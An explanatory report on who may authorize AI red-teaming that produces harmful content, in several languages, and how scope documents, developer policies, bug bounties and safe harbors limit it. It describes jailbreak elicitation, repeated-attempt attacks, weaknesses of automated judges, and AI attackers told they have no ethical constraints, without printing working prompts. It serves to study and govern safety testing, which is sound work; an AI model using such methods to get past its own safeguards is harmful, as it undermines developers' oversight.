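# Authorization and scope for generating harmful content in different languages during AI red-team evaluation

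## What red-team evaluation is and why it produces harmful content

Red-team evaluation is a structured test in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail, so that its developers can measure the failure and fix it. The term was already used in computer security for staged attacks on an organisation's own networks and buildings. A 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, defined AI red-teaming as an organised search for a system's weaknesses, often in collaboration with its developer, and counted harmful or discriminatory outputs among those weaknesses. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes that definition and dates OpenAI's use of outside testers to 2022, when the company was preparing the image generator DALL-E 2.

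Testers of a language model are usually looking for harmful text, such as dangerous instructions, a threat, or a message for defrauding someone, so a successful test usually produces it. Most of the rules around red-teaming exist because testers deliberately produce content that the system's owner forbids everyone else to produce.

Harmful content here means output that the test programme's own policy classes as harmful, whether or not it is illegal. The programme needs to set that policy before testing, because common sense does not settle what counts as harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten test requests that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model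 that answered all ten would have scored as very unsafe, even though only one answer would clearly have broken the policy.

### One test, step by step

Suppose a company is about to offer its chat assistant in Indonesia and wants to know whether the assistant will help with fraud in Javanese. Javanese is the target language, meaning the language, dialect or script in which testers run and judge a given test. A tester who speaks it writes a prompt asking for a message to trick an elderly person out of money. If the model declines, the tester may try again within the programme's limits. Trying to draw a particular output or capability from a model is called elicitation.

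A grader, which the literature calls a judge, then has to grade the reply. The judge can be a human reader, a program that searches for fixed phrases, or another language model. Using one large language model (LLM) to grade another's outputs is called LLM-as-a-judge. It is attractive because it costs less than human grading, which *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes as often the most faithful method, but expensive, hard to scale, and usually reliant on very few graders.

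A graded failure becomes a finding when the tester writes it up. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's usual format includes the prompt and reply, the category of harm, a risk level on a fixed scale, and notes on how the tester chose that level. The developer then compares the finding with its policies, which takes some judgment. Some outputs break an existing rule, others are unpleasant but allowed, and occasionally the developer discovers that it has no rule covering the output.

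The developer then fixes the problem, which might involve further training, a new filter or closer monitoring. The developer can also use the tester's prompts as the starting point for an automated test to repeat on later versions. For instance, open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps around misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm imagery, and OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand some of the testers' prompts into a larger test set. In the Javanese case, the repeat test has to be in Javanese too, because safeguards are weaker in some languages than in others and a fix that works in English may not work in Javanese.

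### Why a count of refusals is not enough

Much published work roughly counts how often the model refuses, which is simpler and avoids the unpleasant material. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge marks as having drawn out the unwanted behaviour. Most studies of jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) treat safety as refusal, but Chouldechova and colleagues report that researchers increasingly question this.

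The simplest judge looks for a stock refusal phrase at the start of the reply and counts anything else as a successful attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, a 2026 paper, gives an example in which a model was asked to promote a poisonous household product to children and warned of the dangers instead. The warning contained none of the recognised phrases, so the paper's phrase-matching program recorded a successful attack. The problem gets worse in other languages, because a list of English refusal phrases will match nothing in a refusal written in Javanese, and every such refusal would count as a successful attack.

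Even an accurate count of non-refusals doesn't show how many jailbreaks succeeded. One data set in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak attempts, and its builders had left out every refusal. If every non-refusal counts as a failure, the safeguards failed 330 times, but human labelers counted 73 successful jailbreaks.

A reply can contain harmful text without answering the request. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a model that was asked about physical assault and responded with harmful text about assault on the internet. A reply can also be full of toxic language but useless, while a dangerous answer may be written in neutral prose. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) summarises a proposal by Cai and colleagues to score separately whether the reply violated a safeguard,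 whether it had enough substance to be useful, and whether its harmful content was accurate or merely sounded harmful. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) instead separates the severity of the harm, the match with the request and the level of detail.

Nobody can answer these questions without the output. Instructions that would work are a different finding from confident instructions that wouldn't, and a refusal rate doesn't distinguish between them. For tests in the natural sciences, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking whether the model changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved in doing harm. Only a specialist can judge that, and the researchers expect judges to need more knowledge as models improve.

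Refusals can also be misleading. Kapoor and colleagues compared four open models, none of which gave a harmful answer in its single most likely reply to any test request. But the estimated probability that another reply to the same request would be harmful differed by about two orders of magnitude across the models, so checking only the most likely replies would have made them look equally safe.

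How much harmful content a programme needs depends on what it is meant to find out. Some red teaming aims only to show that a safeguard can fail, and one documented failure is enough for that. Measuring a failure rate takes many attempts, and the number of attempts changes what the rate means. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply each time, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a study, re-examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, that compared a best-of-392 result with a rival method's single try. If a test plan omits the number of attempts, readers can't interpret the score, and it is harder to estimate how much harmful material the testers will end up holding.

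An LLM judge can partly replace human readers. Mu compared six automated graders with human labels. The best, JADES, splits the request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. On a set of 400 replies, it agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly marked 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. That set came from the same work that introduced JADES, so the result calls for some caution, though JADES also came first on the set of 330. On that set, the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, did much worse. About a third of the replies it marked as successful jailbreaks were unsuccessful according to the human labels. Both sets are in English only, and Mu warns that the results may not hold in other languages.

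Uneven error does more damage than error as such. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the judge will report, on average, is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems with the same true attack success rate and still report different rates for them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, it correctly flags 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, so it reports a rate of 0.46. On the other, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 0.60. They use this example to warn against comparing systems, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing languages. A judge that is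 less accurate in Javanese than in English could show a safety gap where there is none, or hide a real one. Someone who reads the target language therefore has to check at least a sample of the replies, including harmful ones.

### Testing a model and testing a product

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful output. They act at different points in the system, so evaluators need to know which ones were active to interpret a harmful reply.

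Early in development, testers may get a model with no safeguards, so harmful answers are expected. These answers show the developer what the model can do and what later safeguards will have to prevent. According to Ahmad and colleagues, such a model is harder to use and less helpful than a finished one, so testing may not reveal the full extent of what the model can do, and the results can go out of date once the developer updates it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) adds that testing at this stage would not necessarily find gaps in safeguards added later.

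Testers can run a safety-trained model without its surrounding filters to see whether the model itself refuses when it should. If it writes the fraudulent Javanese message, the training has failed for that prompt, even though a filter might have caught the message before any customer saw it.

The finished product has all its safeguards in place, and a member of the public could have obtained any harmful reply it gives a tester. Such a reply does not necessarily mean that every safeguard failed, because the company enforces some policies by monitoring use and acting against accounts rather than through refusals. However, users already have access by the time the live product is tested. Developers can test a nearly complete version before release, but it may lack the public version's enforcement and detection.

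The difference matters for permission as well as measurement. Outsiders normally need the developer to give them access to an unreleased model without safeguards, but anyone with an account can try to bypass the live product's safeguards, with or without permission.

### Where written permission comes from

The practice of getting written permission comes from penetration testing, in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security of a system or network. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for the US standards agency NIST, note that this often involves real attacks on real systems and data. A tester may therefore do the same things as a criminal, but with the owner's consent. The security vendor CodeAnt AI summarizes the main US and British computer-crime statutes as depending on whether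 the access was authorized. A vendor's summary is no substitute for the statutes, but it explains why testers want signed permission before they start.

AI red-teaming uses three terms from this work. Authorization is permission, from someone entitled to give it, to do in a test what would otherwise be forbidden. Scope is the stated limits of that permission: the systems, harms, languages, methods, people and dates it covers. Rules of engagement are written instructions, based on the scope, for what testers may do, must not do and must report. According to NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, the organisation sets these rules before the test begins, and the team can then carry out the defined activities without asking again.

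According to Scarfone and colleagues, the rules of engagement cover acts that the organisation's own policies usually prohibit. To depart from the rules, a tester needs specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed them or is in command. If part of the network belongs to someone else, that owner usually has to consent in writing too. Testers may also carry a short memo listing what they are allowed to do and whom to call.

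Testers with written authorization can still be arrested if officials dispute who had the authority to grant it, as a case in Iowa shows. In September 2019 two penetration testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse at night with written authorization from the state's judicial branch. According to an Ars Technica report reposted by SoylentNews, deputies arrived, telephoned the officials named in the letter and were satisfied. Six law enforcement officials told the men they were free to go, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026). The sheriff then arrived, said that the courthouse was under his jurisdiction and that he had authorized nothing, and had both men arrested.

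State officials apologised to the county and blamed confusion over the test's scope. The document allowed lock-picking, but it permitted only limited physical bypass and instructed the testers to talk their way in. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) maintain in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the judicial branch had authorized physical testing at five locations. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, and in January 2026, more than six years after the test, the defendants in the men's lawsuit agreed to pay them $600,000.

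AI developers can borrow most of these practices from penetration testing, but the practices don't fit red-teaming perfectly. A penetration tester can close off the access they gained, whereas harmful text still exists after the test, and anyone with a copy can share it.

Anyone planning a red-team evaluation therefore has to settle who may authorize it, what the authorization covers, and who may receive the output. A developer can exempt a tester from its own usage rules, but not from criminal law. Permission to test a model for fraud in English does not obviously extend to Javanese, or to another category of harm. In an evaluation, the output stays with the testers, whereas in a deployment experiment, a trial in ordinary use, it reaches people who may never have agreed to take part.

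## Who can authorize testers to generate harmful content

Testers may need permission from more than one organization, because each can generally lift only the restrictions it controls. The developer can waive the rules it wrote for its model, but testers often reach the model through another company's servers or work for an employer with its own rules. Criminal law applies to testers whatever any company agrees to.

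| Source of permission | What it can waive | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its terms of use, its account bans, its own right to sue | Other companies' terms, third parties' rights, criminal law |
| Cloud host or reseller | Its own terms and account bans | The developer's terms, third parties' rights, criminal law |
| Employer | Workplace rules on what staff may write, view and store | Both companies' terms, third parties' rights, criminal law |
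| Ethics board | The institution's bar on starting research without review | Both companies' terms, third parties' rights, criminal law |
| State | Criminal liability, by statute or, less securely, by a policy of not prosecuting | Usually, the developer's freedom to refuse access |

A university researcher might want to run the Javanese fraud test on a commercial model that she rents through a cloud company. Her ethics board, which looked mainly at the risks to participants, has approved the study, and her department lets her store fraudulent messages on its computers. Neither approval changes her contract with the cloud company or the developer, and either company could close her account on the first day of testing.

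Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who use its model Claude through cloud providers and resellers, and to the end users of other companies' products built on Claude. A bank that builds a chat assistant on Claude can invite testers to attack the assistant, but they are still bound by Anthropic's rules.

The host may also monitor prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, automated classifiers look for breaches of Google's policies, and the company may log prompts when suspicious activity needs investigation. If the host doesn't know about the test, the researcher looks like a customer attempting fraud.

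OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, requires them to get approval before red-team testing. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* explains that most model and provider terms don't support such testing. Applicants describe the research, name the models and providers, and give the types of technique and the timeline. OpenRouter generally takes five business days to answer, and approval is at its discretion. Customers who test without approval risk losing access to particular models or providers, or to the whole platform. Opting out of prompt storage doesn't remove this risk, because some safety classifiers check prompts during processing.

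Automated red-teaming can add another supplier whose terms apply, because the model that writes the attacks also has terms of use. Anthropic forbids using its products to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If the target's owner has agreed to the attack, the tester is arguably not circumventing anything, but it would be sensible to ask both companies. OpenAI sells a red-teaming service to businesses, and OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells them to submit only assets "that you own or are expressly authorized to test".

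### What the developers' policies currently say

OpenAI has the bluntest wording of the three big developers compared here. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November 2026, forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The changelog entry for that version lists changes on other subjects, so both bans are probably older.

OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners, case by case. It considers the partner's identity, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The only example in OpenAI's policy concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Elsewhere the policy allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", although this appears in a passage about training rival models. The policy doesn't define the boundary between benchmarking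 and unsolicited safety testing, and a published set of harmful requests could plausibly count as either.

Anthropic's policy prohibits bypassing guardrails, including by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so Anthropic can permit it. The policy page is undated, but *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, gives an effective date of 12 November 2026.

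Two other provisions in Anthropic's policy are easy to mistake for permission to test. One allows security research on computer systems with their owner's authorization, but it is an exception to the rules on hacking, and the ban on jailbreaking is in another part of the document. The other lets users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards so that filters don't block legitimate work in those fields. Approval to work with looser filters doesn't include permission to attack them, and testing for fraud content in Javanese would fall outside both fields.

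The US version of Google's terms of service (2026), effective 30 July 2026, bans jailbreaking and adversarial prompting "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, also bans circumventing safety filters. Under that policy, Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm.

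The word "may" leaves that decision with Google. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains that the update added language on exceptions, including academic ones, without changing enforcement. A scientist whose account Google suspends can cite the exception in an appeal but can't count on it beforehand.

All three companies therefore allow for authorized testing, but none lets outsiders decide for themselves that their research qualifies. Google's terms also let it delete the Google Account of someone who materially or repeatedly breaks the rules, and for many people that account holds their email and files.

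Permission to generate an output doesn't automatically include permission to reuse it. Anthropic requires prior authorization for training an AI model on Claude's outputs, so a team that wants to train its own automated judge on the harmful replies it collects should request that too. OpenAI's ban is narrower, covering only the training of models meant as alternatives to its own, but it expressly includes outputs first obtained in an evaluation.

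### The routes in

Staff are the simplest case, since their employer owns the model and can exempt them from its rules. They can also test versions that nobody outside the company has seen. However, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that company reports on internal red-teaming are largely impossible to reproduce and that mismatched incentives limit trust in them. They also doubt that internal teams are large or diverse enough to represent users around the world, which is a particular problem for testing in many languages.

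Contracted experts can fill some of that gap. When OpenAI (2023) invited applications for its Red Teaming Network, the fields it sought included languages and linguistics, and its selection criteria included fluency in more than one language. Members were paid and could contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI chose which members tested each model, and they worked under non-disclosure agreements, although the company had historically published many of the findings. A linguist in the network could therefore have had clear permission to produce harmful text in Javanese but been barred from telling Javanese speakers what she had found.

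Early-access schemes give researchers more say over what they test. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited outsiders to build new evaluations of unreleased models, or controlled demonstrations of how their capabilities could cause serious harm. OpenAI said this would not replace its formal safety testing or red-teaming, and closed applications on 10 January 2025. OpenAI also had a Researcher Access Program, which it described in 2023 as providing credits for using its products. It did not mention an exemption from its usage policy in that description.

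Government institutes and specialist evaluators usually arrange testing directly with developers. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the nonprofit METR among the organizations that have tested its models. Anthropic also brings in outside experts to test its models on topics covered by its usage policy. A government institute may have more expertise and better security than a university, but it still depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model, unless a law requires the developer to provide it.

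Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are open to more people. They were already common in computer security in 2024, but Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic was then starting to test one, by invitation, through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organizations. By May 2025, Anthropic had finished one invitation-only programme and was starting another to test the filters on its new model, Claude Opus 4, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

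Bounties tend to reward a particular kind of finding. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get a model to give forbidden answers whatever the request. Getting Claude to write one fraudulent message in Javanese is a useful finding, but it is not a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks, although the company periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, that researchers can apply to join.

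A programme that lists jailbreaks as out of scope withholds permission to attempt them as well as payment for finding them, so the general ban still applies. A company that accepts reports of jailbreaks has not necessarily authorized people to look for them.

### Researchers with no agreement

Everyone else either tests without permission or doesn't test. Those who test without permission have found a lot. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outside researchers discovered after release, including weaknesses in low-resource languages, which have relatively little text available for training. People who speak these languages may be well placed to find such weaknesses but unlikely to be invited to test. Longpre and colleagues also describe a strong impression in the field that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into the company's programmes. They say that applicants without connections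 may never hear back.

The researchers knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They describe only one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or justification. They withhold most of the other details to protect people's anonymity, so readers can't check them. Much of the remaining evidence comes from informal discussions with people who had gone ahead with safety research. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out people the rules had already deterred.

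Lawsuits are a less likely but serious risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorized access to a computer, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to attacks made by prompting a model. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged in its motion to dismiss that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

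Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two voluntary promises. One is a legal safe harbor, under which a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The company would treat their work as authorized under the computer-crime statute, make no claim under the copyright statute, and waive conflicting terms of use for that research only. If someone else sued, the company would make known that the research was done in good faith.

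The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts, since researchers can lose access even if nobody sues them. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, reinstate those it had penalized by mistake, and provide a transparent appeal. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. In return, researchers would test only systems in scope, report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and avoid violating privacy or harming users.

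The central dispute is over who decides what counts as good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, several developers already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorized account access. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that the company should not have this power. Otherwise, a company embarrassed by a finding could withdraw protection from the researcher who made it, and researchers would have to trust the company not to do this before they started work.

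Developers reasonably worry that a fraudster could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, which a court could examine afterwards, so someone who used the output for fraud would not be protected. That answer is convincing for lawsuits, which move slowly.

Account bans are harder to address, because a filter has to react within seconds to a prompt that looks the same whoever typed it. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest two solutions. Developers could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, with each institution responsible for any misuse through its own access keys. Or developers could keep control of access and submit to a transparent, preferably independent, appeals process. Under the first option, the university in the Javanese example could authorize testers, but only because the developer had delegated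 that power to it.

### What developers have adopted since

OpenAI was the first to act on the proposal, though only in part. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Three of the researchers then made their case to government. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) points out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research and that AI safety research had no equivalent. Under the 2026 policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, permission still depends on the company's approval or its own programmes.

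The closest thing to a common standard is HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). An organization that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. Much of this matches the 2024 proposal for a legal safe harbor, but the announcement mentions no equivalent of the promised appeals and reinstatement for suspended accounts.

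HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* describes an optional framework that covers attempts to get past a model's safety measures. Adopting it does not change which systems a programme includes. HackerOne agrees with Longpre and colleagues about good faith. Its guidance, which is worded for security research, says that a breach of good faith should not be "unilaterally determined by an organization". It says the two sides should try to agree, and look to best practice if they can't. This is better than letting the organization decide alone, but the guidance does not specify who decides if they still disagree.

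The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. If the bank with the Claude-based assistant adopted it, it could promise not to sue people who attack the assistant, but it couldn't promise this on Anthropic's behalf. Many companies build products on models they rent, so a safe harbor badge on a product may cover less than a tester assumes. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't say that Anthropic has adopted this framework.

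### Models that anyone can download

Testers don't need an account to use an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The only permission a tester needs from the developer is the licence that comes with the download. Longpre and colleagues say that so much independent red-teaming used Meta's Llama models partly because researchers running them on their own machines did not risk losing an account.

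The licence can still restrict testing. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which governs downloadable medical models, forbids attempts to override or circumvent safety filters. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access for relying on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. Such clauses are hard to enforce when the developer can't see the prompts, but a university's lawyers will probably still review them. If the researcher rents a server to run the model, the host's terms also apply. Local testing also doesn't cover the filters and monitoring around a commercial product.

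### Why the owner's consent is not enough

Much of this system rests on an argument that people seldom spell out:

1. The rule against drawing harmful content from a model is its owner's rule.
2. Whoever makes a rule can exempt someone from it.
3. The owner has exempted this tester for this test.
4. The output stays with the testers, so it harms nobody else.
5. Generating content is permissible if it breaks no rule and harms nobody else.
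6. Therefore, the tester may generate the content.

The argument works fairly well for the Javanese fraud message because nobody receives the message, no real person appears in it, and the main obstacle was the developer's own policy. The arrests in Iowa showed that the third premise needs checking, but a signed document from the right person can usually settle it.

The first premise is the weak one because the owner's rule is often not the only rule that applies. A model might reproduce a copyrighted book, reveal someone's private details or create a sexual image of an identifiable person. The people concerned have rights that don't come from the developer's terms, so the developer can't waive them. The fourth premise also fails in some of these cases, since making the material may wrong the person even if it never leaves the test system.

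The contract may even put the cost on the tester. To the extent the law allows, Google requires business users to cover its losses from third-party legal proceedings, including government actions, over their unlawful use of its services. HackerOne's framework is more favorable to testers because adopters promise to support the researcher, but that support doesn't extinguish the third party's claim.

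Criminal law sets the sharpest limit on what a model owner can authorize. The argument for relying on the owner's consent probably seems stronger than it is because it comes from computer security. If a hacking offence consists of unauthorized access, the owner's consent removes an element of the offence. But an offence of making or possessing certain material may not depend on authorization, in which case the model owner's consent is irrelevant. Longpre and colleagues accept this limit. Their safe harbor would protect only against civil liability, and they warn that knowingly prompting a model for some kinds of content, particularly images and video, can be illegal in some jurisdictions even for red-teaming.

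Only the state can remove that liability. Longpre and colleagues recommend clear government guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbors for testing illegal content, which may need legislation to be reliable. In the UK, for example, a statute lets ministers make regulations creating a technology testing defence for authorized testers. A prosecution policy is quicker to adopt but gives testers weaker protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but its definition of that research concerns security flaws in computers. Longpre and colleagues broadened the definition to include harmful outputs, but their version doesn't bind prosecutors.

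### When a government decides who may test

States can also obstruct testing that a developer is willing to allow. The Trump administration had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute before release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October 2026 that the administration had reversed that decision, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so this account of the reversal relies on the Telegraph's reporting.

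The report describes a request and mentions no law behind it, so the developers could apparently still have given the institute access legally, but only by going against their own government. The British government's backing didn't solve the institute's problem because the models belonged to American companies. The reported reversal lets developers share unreleased models with the institute again but doesn't require them to.

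## What a scope document permits and forbids

A scope document turns a general permission into limits that a tester can check before typing anything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, fits the main limits of a jailbreak contest on one page. Only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, a coding application, is in scope. Contestants must find a single prompt that, in a clean chat, gets the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI accepted applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026 and vetted the applicants. A non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, reply and finding.

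Nearly every phrase in the announcement rules something out. Contestants are outside the scope if they reach GPT-5.5 through a different OpenAI product or ask it for fraud messages. But the announcement sets no limit on attempts and gives no emergency contact. Accepted contestants presumably get those details later, and they need them before they start.

### How planners arrive at the limits

Ahmad and colleagues describe four main steps in OpenAI's external testing. The company chooses the testers, decides which model versions they get, gives them interfaces and instructions, and turns the results into repeatable tests.

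Before choosing testers, staff consider who might use the model to do harm, how, and to whom. Internal teams usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then narrow or widen them. These priorities shape the choice of testers, along with languages spoken, profession, education, age, gender and location. For GPT-4, OpenAI concentrated on natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power, while for DALL-E 3 it focused more on misleading images and biased depictions. Even if fraud is added to the scope, a team of chemists may include nobody who can judge a fraud message in the target language.

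The instructions given to testers may describe the model and its existing safeguards, explain the interface, list the priority risks and specify a format for findings. Testers looking for new risks often get open-ended instructions, while those in more structured campaigns may get fixed topics and assumptions about who the attacker is.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out fifteen red-teaming steps for companies that build or provide products based on language models. Managers decide to hold a test (step 1) and find the money and people, including any outside firm (step 2). The red team writes the plan and its scope (step 3), prepares the test environment (step 4) and agrees whom to alert if something goes wrong (step 5). It then works out which harms are plausible for the product (step 6), turns them into attack plans (step 7) and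 carries them out (step 8), keeping records throughout (step 9). After the team closes the test down (step 10), analysis and reports follow (steps 11 to 13). The product's managers then plan the fixes and check that they worked (steps 14 and 15).

In this sequence the team sets the scope before it has worked out the risks in detail, so the institute lets the team refine or change the scope for each attack plan. One attack might run against the live product and another against a development copy. A company testing its own product can make these changes easily, but an outside tester can't widen her own permission and has to go back to whoever granted it.

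### Which system, which harms and which methods

A scope should name the model version, because developers often update a model without renaming the product. OpenAI's bounty names one model. Anthropic's bounty gives accepted participants free access to an alias, a label that points to its most advanced model with the filters currently in use. They may use it only for authorized red-teaming. An alias keeps testers working on current safeguards, but a prompt tested in May may meet different filters from one tested in March. A study comparing languages needs a fixed version, because an update halfway through could look like a difference between languages.

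Ahmad and colleagues describe three kinds of interface that OpenAI has given testers. Direct programmatic access suits automated runs, the consumer product shows what a customer would experience, and a specialised feedback platform can display several replies side by side. Automated runs can produce far more harmful text than one person typing, so permission for direct access should include a cap on how much text testers generate.

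The Japan AI Safety Institute adds that the plan should state whether testers will attack the live product or a copy. Attacks on the live product can slow it down for customers and, if it learns from its users, damage it. Using a copy avoids this, but the results may differ. The plan should also state how much testers will know about the system's internals. If the company rents its model from a commercial provider, testers usually have to treat it as a black box.

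Harm categories can be vague. For a later version of Operator, its web-browsing agent, OpenAI reported results in thirteen categories of disallowed content. None is named fraud, which would probably come under "illicit/non-violent" with many other offences. A tester with permission for that whole category could spend a week testing requests about drug dealing and never test any about fraud.

A category therefore needs a rule for deciding what counts. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects in the real world, lists such a rule among the requirements for a red-teaming challenge, along with detailed instructions and rules of engagement. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) says that jailbreaks don't qualify if, for example, they produce rude language or return information easily found through a search engine. Such exclusions keep out a lot of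 worthless material, but they need care in multilingual testing, because information that is easy to find in English may be hard to find in another language.

Rules on methods can change what a success means. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had ten questions on biology and chemistry, and offered a separate prize to the first team to answer them all using several prompts. The 2026 contest has five questions, and the only advertised prize for answering them all requires a single prompt, so wins from the two years are not directly comparable.

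Other limits on methods protect third parties. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to avoid overloading commercial services they rent. OpenAI requires anyone testing the connections between its agents and outside tools to follow the terms of the companies involved.

Automated attackers need different limits from human testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed the instructions for 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Instructions for people frequently list things not to do, while instructions for AI attackers often claim that the attacker is free of ethical constraints. That claim is a poor way to get an attacker to respect a scope, so a programme that uses one should build its limits into the surrounding software, for example with a counter that ends the run after a set number of prompts.

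### How many attempts, until when, and whom to call

Time limits in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some exercises allowed a fixed number of queries, and others ran until the results converged.

Failing to find a behavior is stronger evidence of its absence when testers have made more attempts. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports ten runs of each test of the agent's ability to act autonomously, with a maximum of 400 steps per run. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of failing all ten runs. Ten straight failures are therefore good evidence against a high success rate but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

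A scope that sets a success-rate threshold should also set the number of trials. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, accepts certain attacks on its agents only if they work at least 50% of the time. If a tester tries an attack ten times, an attack with a true success rate of only 30% would still meet that threshold in about 15% of such tests.

End dates matter because a permission can expire while the model is still available. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced in *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) that testing of GPT-5.5 would end on 27 July and that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after that. A jailbreak attempt on GPT-5.5 that was authorized on 26 July would therefore presumably breach the usage policy on 28 July. An end date should also prompt cleanup. In the Japanese sequence, the red team announces that its attacks have finished and asks the product's managers to close temporary accounts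 and restore any defences they had relaxed.

The scope document also needs to name a contact for unexpected problems. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the red team to agree beforehand on the likely damage, the criteria for stopping or continuing, and the procedure for repairs. Testers should report urgent and critical flaws immediately, without waiting for the final report. The institute also warns that a real attack may happen during the test, when confusion over who is doing what could delay the response. Some problems need a different contact. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, for instance, sends people who find ordinary software flaws to a separate reporting channel.

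### How far an output may go

The hardest limit to set is how complete a harmful output may become before the tester has to stop. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks planners to choose a "confirmation level" in advance. They can show only that an attack might succeed, collect evidence of how likely it is to succeed, or confirm that it does.

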